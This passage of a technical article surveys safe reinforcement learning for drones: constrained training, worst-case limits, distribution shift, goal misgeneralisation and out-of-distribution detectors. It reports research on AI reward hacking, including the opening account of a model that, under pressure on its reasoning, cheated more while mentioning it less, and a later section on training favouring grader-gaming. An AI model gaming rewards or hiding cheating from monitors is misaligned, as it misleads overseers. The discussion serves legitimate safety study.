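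In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning it. Google's engineers ended up with a model that cheated somewhat more and was harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

Reward hacking is still common in language-model agents. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. That percentage should not be applied to drones, because a flight controller has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can use a computer. But drone designers also train on recorded results, and they would be wise to check those records against something the agent's reward does not depend on, such as a second camera on the ground.

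### A limit that sets its own price

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit to the ordinary kind. The agent still receives a reward r after each action, and the program records a cost c alongside it. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. The designers choose d, which they can state in the guideline's own terms, such as "no more than 5% of flights". They no longer have to guess how many points a violation is worth.

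In the delivery example, a 5% limit sets d at 0.05. The best drone then flies direct on a randomly chosen half of its flights and averages 2 points.

An algorithm can find this policy with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is a fine that the algorithm adjusts by itself. The problem becomes

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution as two alternating steps. The algorithm first improves the policy with the fine held at λ. It then compares the measured cost with the limit and changes the fine:

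λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η determines how fast the fine moves. If the drone strays too often, the fine goes up, and if it strays less than the limit allows, the fine comes down. With η set at 120, a cost of 10% against a limit of 5% raises the fine by 6 points, and a cost of zero lowers it by 6. If the agent switches fully to whichever route is worth more, training goes like this:

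| Batch of flights | Fine λ | Worth of direct route (4 − 0.1λ) | Route taken | Flights that stray | Next fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | Direct | 10% | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.4 | Direct | 10% | 12 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.4 | Direct | 10% | 42 |
| 8 | 42 | −0.2 | Detour | 0% | 36 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.4 | Direct | 10% | 42 |

From then on the fine swings between 36 and 42, around the 40 that the engineers needed when they set it by hand. If the detour grows to 14 moves and the engineers retrain, the fine automatically climbs to about 80, and the drone again flies direct on half its flights. The main advantage over a fixed fine is that this one adjusts to keep the drone at the same limit. But it adjusts only during training, so a drone in service keeps the trade-off it last learned, even if the wind has changed.

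The table also shows that the drone meets the 5% limit only on average over many batches. If the engineers stopped training after batch 9 and installed that policy, the drone would take the direct route on every flight and stray twice as often as the limit permits. In practice, the policy changes gradually, and some versions of the algorithm reduce the swings between routes. But at a fine of exactly 40 both routes are worth the same, so nothing in the reward keeps the drone splitting its flights evenly between them.

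Theorists distinguish two ways of counting violations during learning. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls a total "soft" if good episodes can cancel bad ones and "hard" if they cannot. In the table, batch 8 is 5 percentage points under the limit and batch 9 is 5 points over, so their soft violation is zero. The hard violation keeps growing by 5 points with every second batch. The paper warns that its guarantees about totals do not make any single episode safe during learning. This is a good reason to train in a simulator, where violations harm no one.

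Small changes to the update rule can change what the limit means. In one experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the multiplier rises by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the limit and falls by 0.01 after any other. Under this rule, the multiplier settles when half of the episodes break the limit. The rule would be useless for the delivery drone, because even if every flight took the direct route, nine in ten would be compliant and the multiplier would fall back to zero.

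*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies Lagrangian training to a simulated drone that measures its distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser scanner. The cost is zero beyond a safe distance and rises to 1 at contact. For example, with a safe distance of 5 metres, an obstacle 3 metres away gives a cost of 0.4. One neural network predicts future reward and a second predicts future cost. For each action, the algorithm multiplies the predicted cost by λ and subtracts the result from the predicted reward, so an action with a high predicted reward can still become less likely if it leads towards a wall.

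Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same technique in *Dynamic-TD3* to plan paths around moving obstacles. They object that ordinary penalties encourage risky trial and error, and they describe their own constraints as strict and hard. That description is too strong for a Lagrange multiplier. As *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out, when the policy is a neural network, the method does not guarantee that the constraints are met even on average.

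Benchmark results support this. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) reports results for several algorithms trained on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One standard Lagrangian method exceeded the limit on four tasks, with average costs between about 27 and 29. Another, which adjusts its multiplier with a technique from control engineering, averaged 56 on a task where a car has to reach a goal.

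Constrained policy optimisation does not use the adjustable fine. Before each change to the policy, it estimates how a small adjustment would affect the reward and the cost. It considers only adjustments small enough for those estimates to be reliable, a range called the trust region. From these, it picks the one that raises the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, it reduces the cost first. Starting from a delivery drone that always takes the detour, it would raise the share of direct flights a little at a time and stop at about half. The estimates contain errors, so the policy may still end up slightly over the limit.

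### Clean on average

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that they all constrain an expectation (an average over many episodes). *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives a simple example of what an average can hide. Of 100 episodes, 90 have no cost and ten have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

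The delivery drone similarly meets a 5% average limit by taking a 10% risk on half its flights and no risk on the others. If the limit applied to every flight, the direct route would be too risky and the drone would always have to take the detour, so its average return would fall from 2 points to 0. Over a hundred deliveries, the drone would stray about five times under the average limit and not at all under the per-flight limit.

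Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the difference matters for agents that learn. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and builds tools in a landscape that changes every time. They added three dilemmas, each meant to make bad conduct pay:

- **No Killing:** cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
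- **Sustainability:** wood is valuable, but each unit beyond eight in an episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature is a violation if it was more than five squares away.

Singh and colleagues compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation, and some variants also end the episode at the first or fourth violation. The second adds the game score and the ethical penalty with a fixed weight on each, and they tried five weights for the penalty. The third is Lagrangian training with a limit on average violations. The fourth, which they favour, sets an allowance for each episode and cancels almost all the credit for the game score once the agent exceeds it.

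In the version that allows one violation, the value of an episode with game score R and v violations is

u = σ(12(1.5 − v)) × R − v

where σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for positive inputs and close to 0 for negative ones. A score of 34 is worth 34 with no violations, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. A second killing therefore wipes out everything the agent earned in that episode, and spotless conduct in the next episode does nothing to restore it. The agent also observes its running totals, because it can't respect an allowance without knowing how much of it is left.

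Singh and colleagues carried out 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per set-up. They scored every agent in the same version of the game, which counted violations but did not punish them or stop play. They counted kills by comparing which creatures were alive before and after each step, because the game's achievement records register each type of creature only once per episode and would have shown the same result for an agent that killed ten cows as for one that killed a single cow.

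The methods were almost indistinguishable in average score and average violations. An agent with no ethical training scored 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered every method's score by 5 or 6 points. Singh and colleagues had expected the methods to have similar averages, because some weighted sum can also reach any combination of average score and average violations that the per-episode method reaches. If one method had done better on averages, they would have suspected that they had tuned the others badly.

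The differences appeared when they looked at individual episodes. They picked three No Killing agents with similar scores and examined about 2,400 episodes for each:

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
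| Fixed weights | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two rows is real but small. It was much wider in the Sustainability dilemma, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the allowance and 3.73 with Lagrangian training. That comparison is less reliable, because one training run collapsed and the agents had little to gain from using their allowance. Proportional Force was not a useful test, because even the agent without ethical training almost never attacked from a distance.

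The allowance had a side effect that the worst-tenth figures do not show. The agent limited to one killing per episode made fuller use of its allowance, killing at least once in 56% of episodes, against 48% for the Lagrangian agent. If even one death is unacceptable, the relevant version is the one with an allowance of zero, which almost never killed and scored 30.9. Raising the allowance from one to four brought no benefit in this dilemma, as the average score fell from 34.2 to 33.2 and the worst episodes got worse.

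Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to an agent with fixed weights. Its worst episodes hardly improved, so the extra information did not account for the difference. They then trained a network to imitate their scoring rule from examples of past episodes. In Proportional Force, no example contained more than one violation, and the network rated some episodes with three violations above episodes with one. A penalty learned from examples with few violations can therefore be badly wrong for worse behavior that the examples don't include.

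All of this took place in a single game where a program can count violations exactly. A drone's designers would first have to count violations just as reliably using cameras and satellite navigation.

### Limits on the worst cases

Designers can also put a limit on the bad episodes themselves. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst share of outcomes, such as the most costly tenth of flights. For a cost Z and a share ε, it is

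CVaR = E[Z, given that Z is among the worst ε of outcomes]

and the constraint becomes CVaR ≤ d. In the case of 90 clean episodes and ten that cost 100, the ordinary average is 10 but the average of the worst tenth is 100. A Lagrangian algorithm with a limit of 25 on the average would lower its fine, because 10 is below 25. With the same limit on the worst tenth it would raise the fine steeply. As Keswani and colleagues show, a limit on the average constrains the worst cases only weakly. An average of 25 is compatible with a worst tenth that averages 250, if all the other episodes cost nothing.

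Suppose the delivery drone flies direct on half its flights. In a hundred flights it strays about five times, so the worst ten flights are those five and five in which it doesn't stray, and their average cost is 0.5. To bring this down to 0.05, the drone could fly direct on only one flight in twenty, for an average of 0.2 points. Because each flight costs either 0 or 1, the limit on the worst tenth works here like an ordinary limit ten times as strict. The limit on the worst tenth is more useful if the cost is the number of people under the drone, because one flight over a school sports day then counts as much as hundreds of flights over a lone dog-walker.

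Keswani and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts the distribution of future costs and sets its multiplier by the worst recent episodes. It kept the average cost below 25 on all ten of their tasks and had the lowest cost on seven. In a driving simulator with random traffic, no algorithm met the cost limit of 0.1, although theirs came closer than most. Their main comparison uses average costs, so it is stronger evidence that targeting the worst cases also lowers the average than that it eliminates them.

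Rare events are also hard to learn from. The worst tenth of a hundred flights is ten flights, and the worst hundredth is one. In Keswani and colleagues' analysis, the possible error in the estimate grows as the share shrinks, roughly tripling from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth. The accidents people care about most are often rarer than one flight in a hundred.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* reviews other kinds of limit. One caps the probability that the cost of an episode exceeds a set amount. Another applies at every state the agent passes through. A third includes the remaining safety allowance in what the agent observes, and is meant to keep the total cost within that allowance in practically every episode. This third kind resembles the running totals in Craftax, and Singh and colleagues name it as a comparison they would like to make next.

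### Where an average is enough

A limit on the average is sometimes appropriate. Singh and colleagues themselves recommend this simpler limit when restraint in one episode can make up for violations in another, as with energy use. Noise from a delivery drone is arguably similar, because a single flight past a bedroom window does very little harm and the total over a month bothers residents. A limit on every flight would ground the drone on the few days when it had to fly low, without making the month noticeably quieter.

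Someone could extend this argument to the playground. A 10% risk on half the flights and a 5% risk on all of them lead to the same expected number of passes over the children, so neither is better if only the total matters. An operator with thousands of flights a year also has a practical reason to think in averages, because it can measure a rate and report it to a regulator.

A limit on the average lets the drone use up its allowance at any time. Suppose half the deliveries take place during school hours and half at night, when the playground is empty. A drone that flies direct on every daytime delivery and takes the detour on every night delivery meets the 5% limit exactly. If daytime deliveries earn even slightly more points, training will produce this policy. Children will then face the full 10% risk on every daytime flight, and the drone will take the detour only when no children are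 there.

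## What the trained drone does when conditions change

In new conditions, a drone may lose its skill, fly as well as before but break its limit more often, or fly well towards the wrong goal. Loss of skill is the easiest to spot, because the other two failures can look like normal operation. Anyone watching Saj and colleagues' overloaded quadrotor, for example, could have seen it sink.

### The same policy in stronger wind

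Suppose the operator moves the delivery drone, which was trained to stray on at most 5% of flights, to a windier town. Gusts there raise the risk of straying on the direct route from 10% to 30%. The drone still takes the direct route half the time, so 15% of all flights now stray, three times the limit.

The policy does not respond to this, because the adjustable fine stopped changing when training ended. The operator can't see the problem in the score either, because the drone loses no points for straying and its average stays at 2. If it were retrained in the new wind, the drone would fly direct on only one flight in six and average about 0.67 points. Without retraining, the operator finds out by counting passes over the playground or hearing from the parents.

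If the change is small, there is a ceiling on how much worse things can get. Suppose the new conditions change the probability of any outcome of a single move by at most ε. Imagine one flight in the old conditions and one in the new, with the same luck wherever possible. At each step the two flights part with a probability of at most ε, so over H steps they part with a probability of at most Hε. Only flights that have parted can end differently, so

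V_new ≤ V_old + Hε

where V is the share of flights that break the rule. Engineers can't measure ε directly, but they can measure wind. If they assume that a change of Δ in wind speed alters the probabilities by at most LΔ, for some constant L, the ceiling becomes

V_new ≤ V_old + HLΔ

and violations rise at most in proportion to the shift. This is the smoothness assumption.

The ceiling is often too high to be useful. If all of the delivery drone's risk comes from one move, the gusts raise the chance of straying on that move by 20 percentage points. The general formula multiplies this by six moves to get a ceiling of 120 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't rise by more than 100. Engineers who know that only one move is exposed, and that the drone makes it on half its flights, get a ceiling of 10 points, which is exactly the rise that occurs. A controller that acts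 fifty times a second takes 250 steps in five seconds, so a change of just 0.4 points per step brings the general formula's ceiling to 100 points.

The smoothness assumption fails wherever a small physical change has a sudden effect. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres a second makes slow headway against a wind of 14 but goes backwards in a wind of 16. A recogniser can switch from "person" to "bush" as the light fades slightly. The formula also assumes that the rule's cost function stays the same. If the council moves the playground under the detour, the formula gives zero extra violations because the wind has not changed, but every flight that takes the detour now passes over the children.

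Conditions may also keep changing. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) studies agents that keep learning after deployment, and argues that a situation can be unsafe simply because it changes faster than the agent can recover. In the experiments, a simulated car merges into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness have a 50% chance of changing at every step. A program forecasts how much the traffic pattern is about to change and compares this with the changes the agent has previously recovered from in time. If the forecast change is larger, the program applies a stricter safety threshold. This reduced violations mainly just after a change.

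Drone controllers that stay fixed in flight cannot recover by learning. The comparison also relies on past shifts, so an operator could learn little from it about a kind of change the agent has never encountered.

### Learned limits on unseen patients

The clearest test of whether a learned limit still holds in new conditions comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to advise simulated diabetes patients on insulin doses and meals. Each agent observes the patient's glucose readings, the insulin still active in the body and recent meals, but not how strongly that patient responds to insulin. The patient also sometimes ignores the advice.

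Kwon and colleagues used eight algorithms for constrained training, including the adjustable fine and constrained policy optimisation. They trained each policy on one patient (a child, an adolescent or an adult with a given type of diabetes and treatment), then tested it without retraining on nine other patients. For the tests, they also lengthened the episodes from one simulated day to seven.

The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. A risk index, where lower is better, gives extra weight to dangerous extremes. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of requirements for the policies.

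| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation) | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag (adjustable fine) | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
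| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag (adjustable fine) | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the training patient and missed both on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and a 10-point drop means about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. The eighth, PCPO, did not deteriorate, but only because it had already failed on the training patient. FOCOPS gave the most consistent results across training runs but had the largest drop, so repeatable training results do not show that the limit will hold elsewhere.

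Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate program that checks each of the agent's actions during use. Their shield predicts the patient's glucose for the most likely doses and steers the agent away from those that would push glucose out of range. The averages below cover all eight algorithms.

| Patients | Average gain in time in range | Smallest and largest gain | Algorithms above 80% with the shield |
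|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 4.5 points | −0.2 and 8.1 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, with pump | 7.8 points | 2.0 and 14.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 points | 0.7 and 11.8 | 5 of 8 |

The gain of 13 to 14 points reported in the abstract applies to two algorithms in the middle row. In the patients without a pump, the shield improved time in range but made glucose swing more widely under three of the algorithms. The shield also did little for PCPO, because the shield chooses mainly among actions that the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It gave a large insulin dose for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food to correct the low, which caused another high.

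The shield had an advantage because it adapted its predictions to each patient's recent readings, and the fixed policy had no comparable way to adapt. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the predictions.

The basic failure should carry over to drones. Drones use the same general-purpose algorithms, which enforce their limits only on average across the training conditions. A patient's hidden response to insulin also resembles a drone's unknown payload or the wind around a new building. The size of the drop does not carry over, because training on a single patient is far narrower than training on thousands of varied simulated drones.

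The shield's success is harder to transfer to drones. Glucose changes slowly enough for a program to predict it two hours ahead, while a drone in a gust has a fraction of a second to react. More importantly, the patient wears a sensor that measures glucose, the quantity the limit applies to, and a delivery drone has no equivalent. Doctors have also agreed on a safe range for glucose, but there is no such agreement about flights over playgrounds.

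### Good flying towards the wrong goal

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation dates from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through levels full of obstacles and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

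The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, so this was not reward hacking. It happened because "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour either one.

A delivery drone could fail in the same way. Suppose it navigates by camera, and every map in the simulator puts the playground beside a river. A drone that learns to avoid riverbanks will have a perfect safety record in the simulator, and its engineers might well certify it on that record. In a town where the playground is in the market square, the drone will fly over the children while avoiding empty riverbanks.

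Adding a few maps with the playground elsewhere may not be enough. Suppose the engineers subtract 50 points for each pass over a playground, and one map has a playground in the market square, on the usual route of the drone that avoids the riverbank. That drone earns 4 − 50 = −46 points on the map, while a careful drone would take a detour worth 0. But if only one training map in a thousand is like this, the mistake lowers the average score by less than 0.05 points. Training that stops when the policy is nearly optimal could easily leave the mistake uncorrected.

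Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If the situations that distinguish the two goals make up at most a fraction ε of training, at least one acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on which goal is easier for the agent to learn.

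One remedy is to choose training situations by regret, the difference between the policy's score and the score the best policy would have achieved in the same situation. A second program searches for the situations with the highest regret, and the drone trains on those. For the drone that avoids riverbanks, regret is zero on the usual maps and 46 points in the market square, so the second program would keep choosing the market square until the drone learned to avoid playgrounds. If the program searched for low scores instead, it might choose maps where a storm has closed every route, from which no drone can learn anything.

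Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret falls at most ε short of the best score under any mix of the simulator's situations. Their experiments used small grid worlds, including one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. Ordinary varied training produced mice that went to the corner. Training by regret did better, and its more advanced versions did best, though some mice still learned the wrong goal.

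The guarantee holds only if the simulator can produce the situations that would expose bad behavior and the reward is correct in them. The second program can move the playground around the map, but it cannot add a school sports day unless someone has built one into the simulator. And if the engineers forgot to subtract points for flying over a sports day, the drone's regret would be zero there, because the written reward does not treat the flight as a mistake.

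### What varied simulation can teach

Engineers mostly prepare drones for new conditions through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator at random. Each simulated flight has its own wind, mass or motor strength, so the agent has to find behaviour that works for all of them. Eschmann and colleagues extended this approach to a single policy that can fly many different aircraft.

Varied training can make a learned limit hold in more places, but it has drawbacks. Suppose the simulator gives the delivery drone calm weather on half its flights, with a 10% risk of straying on the direct route, and gusts on the other half, with a 30% risk. A drone that can't tell the two apart faces an average risk of 20%, so to meet the 5% limit it flies direct on only a quarter of its flights and averages 1 point. It still strays on 7.5% of its flights in gusty weather. A drone that can estimate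 the wind flies direct whenever it is calm and takes the detour in gusts. It meets the same average limit and averages 2 points, but all its violations happen on calm days, when more children are likely to be outside.

Drones can estimate such things from how they respond to their own commands. Hsu and colleagues built this into REFORMA, along with deliberate interference. In their simulator, several learned adversaries try to spoil the flight, and the drone carries out

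(1 − α) × its own command + α × an adversary's command

where α varies up to 0.012. Masses range from 20 to 60 grams and top speeds from 10 to 30 kilometres an hour. A separate network looks at the last 300 states and commands, and from these it estimates the drone's properties and the strength of the interference.

They then raised α to 0.015, slightly above any value used in training. The ordinary policy, trained without adversaries, scored 0.17 for hovering and 0.11 for flying through a gate, while REFORMA scored 0.45 and 0.25. Both policies score close to 0.9 on these tasks when nothing interferes, so REFORMA kept about half its hovering score and less than a third of its gate score. In these simulations, REFORMA clearly outperformed the ordinary policy, but going even slightly outside the training range sharply reduced its scores.

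The evidence from real flights is better for drone racing. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a learned system that beat three human champions. To achieve this, they corrected their simulator with measurements from real flights. They cautioned that the system relied on its surroundings looking as they had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

The largest aircraft in this line of research is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew in 2025 in a US Air Force project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to evade missiles and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights against simulated missiles. Aerospace America does not name the learning method, but the training in randomised simulations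 suggests reinforcement learning. Flight test engineer James Wang said the hope was that real conditions would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations" from training.

Wang and two other participants agreed that the skills had transferred to the real aircraft, but they were judging their own project and gave no figures. They did not measure success by the number of missiles evaded, because some were impossible to evade. The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The crew noticed this unexpected manoeuvre because they were on board, whereas in an uncrewed aircraft it might have passed as an ordinary left turn.

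All these successes involve physical variation, which suits the method for three reasons. Wind and mass vary within a plausible range, so a designer can train across that range without foreseeing each case. A drone trained with masses of 30 and 40 grams will probably manage 35. The drone's sensors also detect the difference at once, since a heavier drone climbs more slowly. And the original reward remains correct, because the drone should still stay near its target whether it weighs 20 grams or 60.

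Morally new scenes have none of these advantages. A playground, a sports day and a funeral don't lie along a scale, and the drone's own movements don't reveal that a scene is morally new. The amount of visual change is also a poor guide to moral importance, since a change that matters enormously, such as a soldier raising his hands, may take up very few pixels, while a snowfall that alters the whole picture may make no moral difference.

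The designers also have to decide what the drone should do in each scene before the simulator can reward it. The delivery drone will learn nothing about crowds from a million flights in random weather over the same empty field. If the designers add crowds, they must set the penalty for flying over one and decide whether it should differ between a crowd sheltering from a flood and one at a football match. They are then writing the guideline again, scene by scene. This is still worth doing for the scenes they can foresee, and a drone trained on fifty kinds of gathering will presumably handle a new kind better than one trained on none.

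### Variety also favours general tricks

Varied training may have a drawback. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward itself, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that.

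An agent trained for a million flights over one map can use all of them to learn that map's best route. If the same number of flights is spread evenly over a thousand maps, the agent has only a thousand flights to learn each map's route, but it can still practice a strategy that works everywhere on all million. If that general strategy earns even slightly more reward early in training, the agent can come to favor it before learning the individual routes well.

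An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, lists the conditions that must hold for this to happen. Reward-seeking must score better on average at the start, and what the agent learns about it in one environment must carry over to others at least as well as ordinary skills do. In simulations with these assumptions, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first. The model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at the task does not improve reward-seeking. The paper describes some of these assumptions as strong and unrealistic.

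Evidence from language models supports the general idea of selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour gains weight with each batch of training:

change in log-weight = k × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and k is a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour found in 1% of attempts with an A of 0.5 therefore gains as much as one found in 50% of attempts with an A of 0.01. Using π and A together predicted the spread of behaviours more accurately than using their starting frequency alone.

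Results on reward-seeking conflict. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and taught them that the grader favored one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

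A flight controller that receives 22 numbers about its own motion cannot represent a grader, so it will not reason about one, though a drone that plans its missions with a language model might. Training can select for any trick that works on every map, whether or not the drone reasons about the grader. Suppose the engineers vary the streets, the weather and the position of the playground, but always count the people below with the same simulated camera. This variety will tend to eliminate tricks that work on only one map, such as flying beside a particular tower block to lose the satellite signal. It will not eliminate approaching under the trees, where the camera misses people, because that works on every map. To eliminate that trick too, the engineers would have to vary the camera.

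## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back

A policy's output doesn't indicate when a situation was missing from its training, so engineers can add a detector, a separate program that scores how unusual each moment of flight is. If the score passes a threshold, the drone switches from the policy to a fallback, such as hovering, returning home or landing.

Practice varies, even among specialists. For *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) asked developers of reinforcement-learning systems a list of safety questions. One developer, who works on keeping small drones apart, measures how far new observations lie from the training data and sets alerts on individual readings. Another, who works on drone routes and battery use, replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this".

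### What the detectors measure

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the average training observation μ. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, D² is also large when the combination of readings is unusual. A drone normally tilts further in stronger wind, so suppose wind and tilt have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is about 2.4, which is unremarkable. If the wind is 1.5 above and the tilt 1.5 below, D² is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

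The method assumes that normal observations form a single, roughly oval cloud. If a drone spends half its time hovering and half cruising at 15 metres a second, a speed of 7.5 metres a second gets the lowest score, even though the drone hardly ever flies at that speed.

Other detectors compare the predictions of several networks, which tend to differ where training data are scarce. Bryant, Gleason and MacAllister (2024), in *Uncertainty Aware Distributional Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, describe such a measure for uncrewed aircraft. Each of their networks predicts the total reward Q that will follow action a in state s, and the variance of the predictions measures the uncertainty:

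U(s, a) = var(Q₁(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a))

The variance among five networks is 0.004 if they value the delivery drone's next move at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 points, and 10 if they value it at 4, −2, 7, 1 and 0. Bryant and colleagues, who work for the drone maker General Atomics, reward the agent in training for exploring states where the networks disagree. After deployment, they would stop the agent from acting when the disagreement is too high. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, uses disagreement among five predictors to slow a simulated quadrotor and, past a threshold, brake it to a hover. That drone learned by imitating an expert, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents trained on reward.

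Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If every playground in the simulator is beside a river, all five networks may rate flying over a playground in a market square as acceptable.

A detector can also predict the drone's next observation from its current one and the chosen action, then measure the error. If a command should move the drone 20 centimetres and it moves 12, the cause may be a heavier load, a headwind or a failing motor. This method requires an accurate model of normal flight, and the error appears only after the drone has acted.

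Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* why one kind of score is rarely enough. An agent may reach a state it seldom visited in training, or its actions may now have different effects in a familiar state. Uncertainty measures can miss changed effects because the networks may all make the same outdated prediction. Earlier detectors based on prediction error could miss unfamiliar states. Prashant and colleagues try to detect both by training networks to reconstruct normal transitions from one state to the next.

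Every score needs a threshold, which conformal prediction can set using normal flights. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 99 normal flights, sort these from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the 95th. If the next flight takes place in the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This works whatever the distribution of the scores, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes.

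But the new flight has to be interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms, acknowledges that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changing surroundings break this condition in use.

The method also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar situations the detector misses. Prashant and colleagues describe their detector as guaranteeing a rate of correct detections, but they calibrate it only on transitions from the training environment. Those data can be used to determine how often the alarm sounds in normal conditions, but not how many unfamiliar situations would score below the threshold.

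### How well they work

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way into the maximum flight time, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics. The table gives averages over all nine faults for four of the detectors. In the second column, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the detector always scored faulty moments higher than normal ones.

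| What the detector measures | Ranking score (AUROC) | Normal moments flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average steps before an alarm (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Patterns in a window of recent readings | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |

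Of the four detectors, prediction error was the best at ranking faulty moments above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues had set its alarm threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. Many faulty moments scored below that threshold, so a drone could crash before the alarm sounded.

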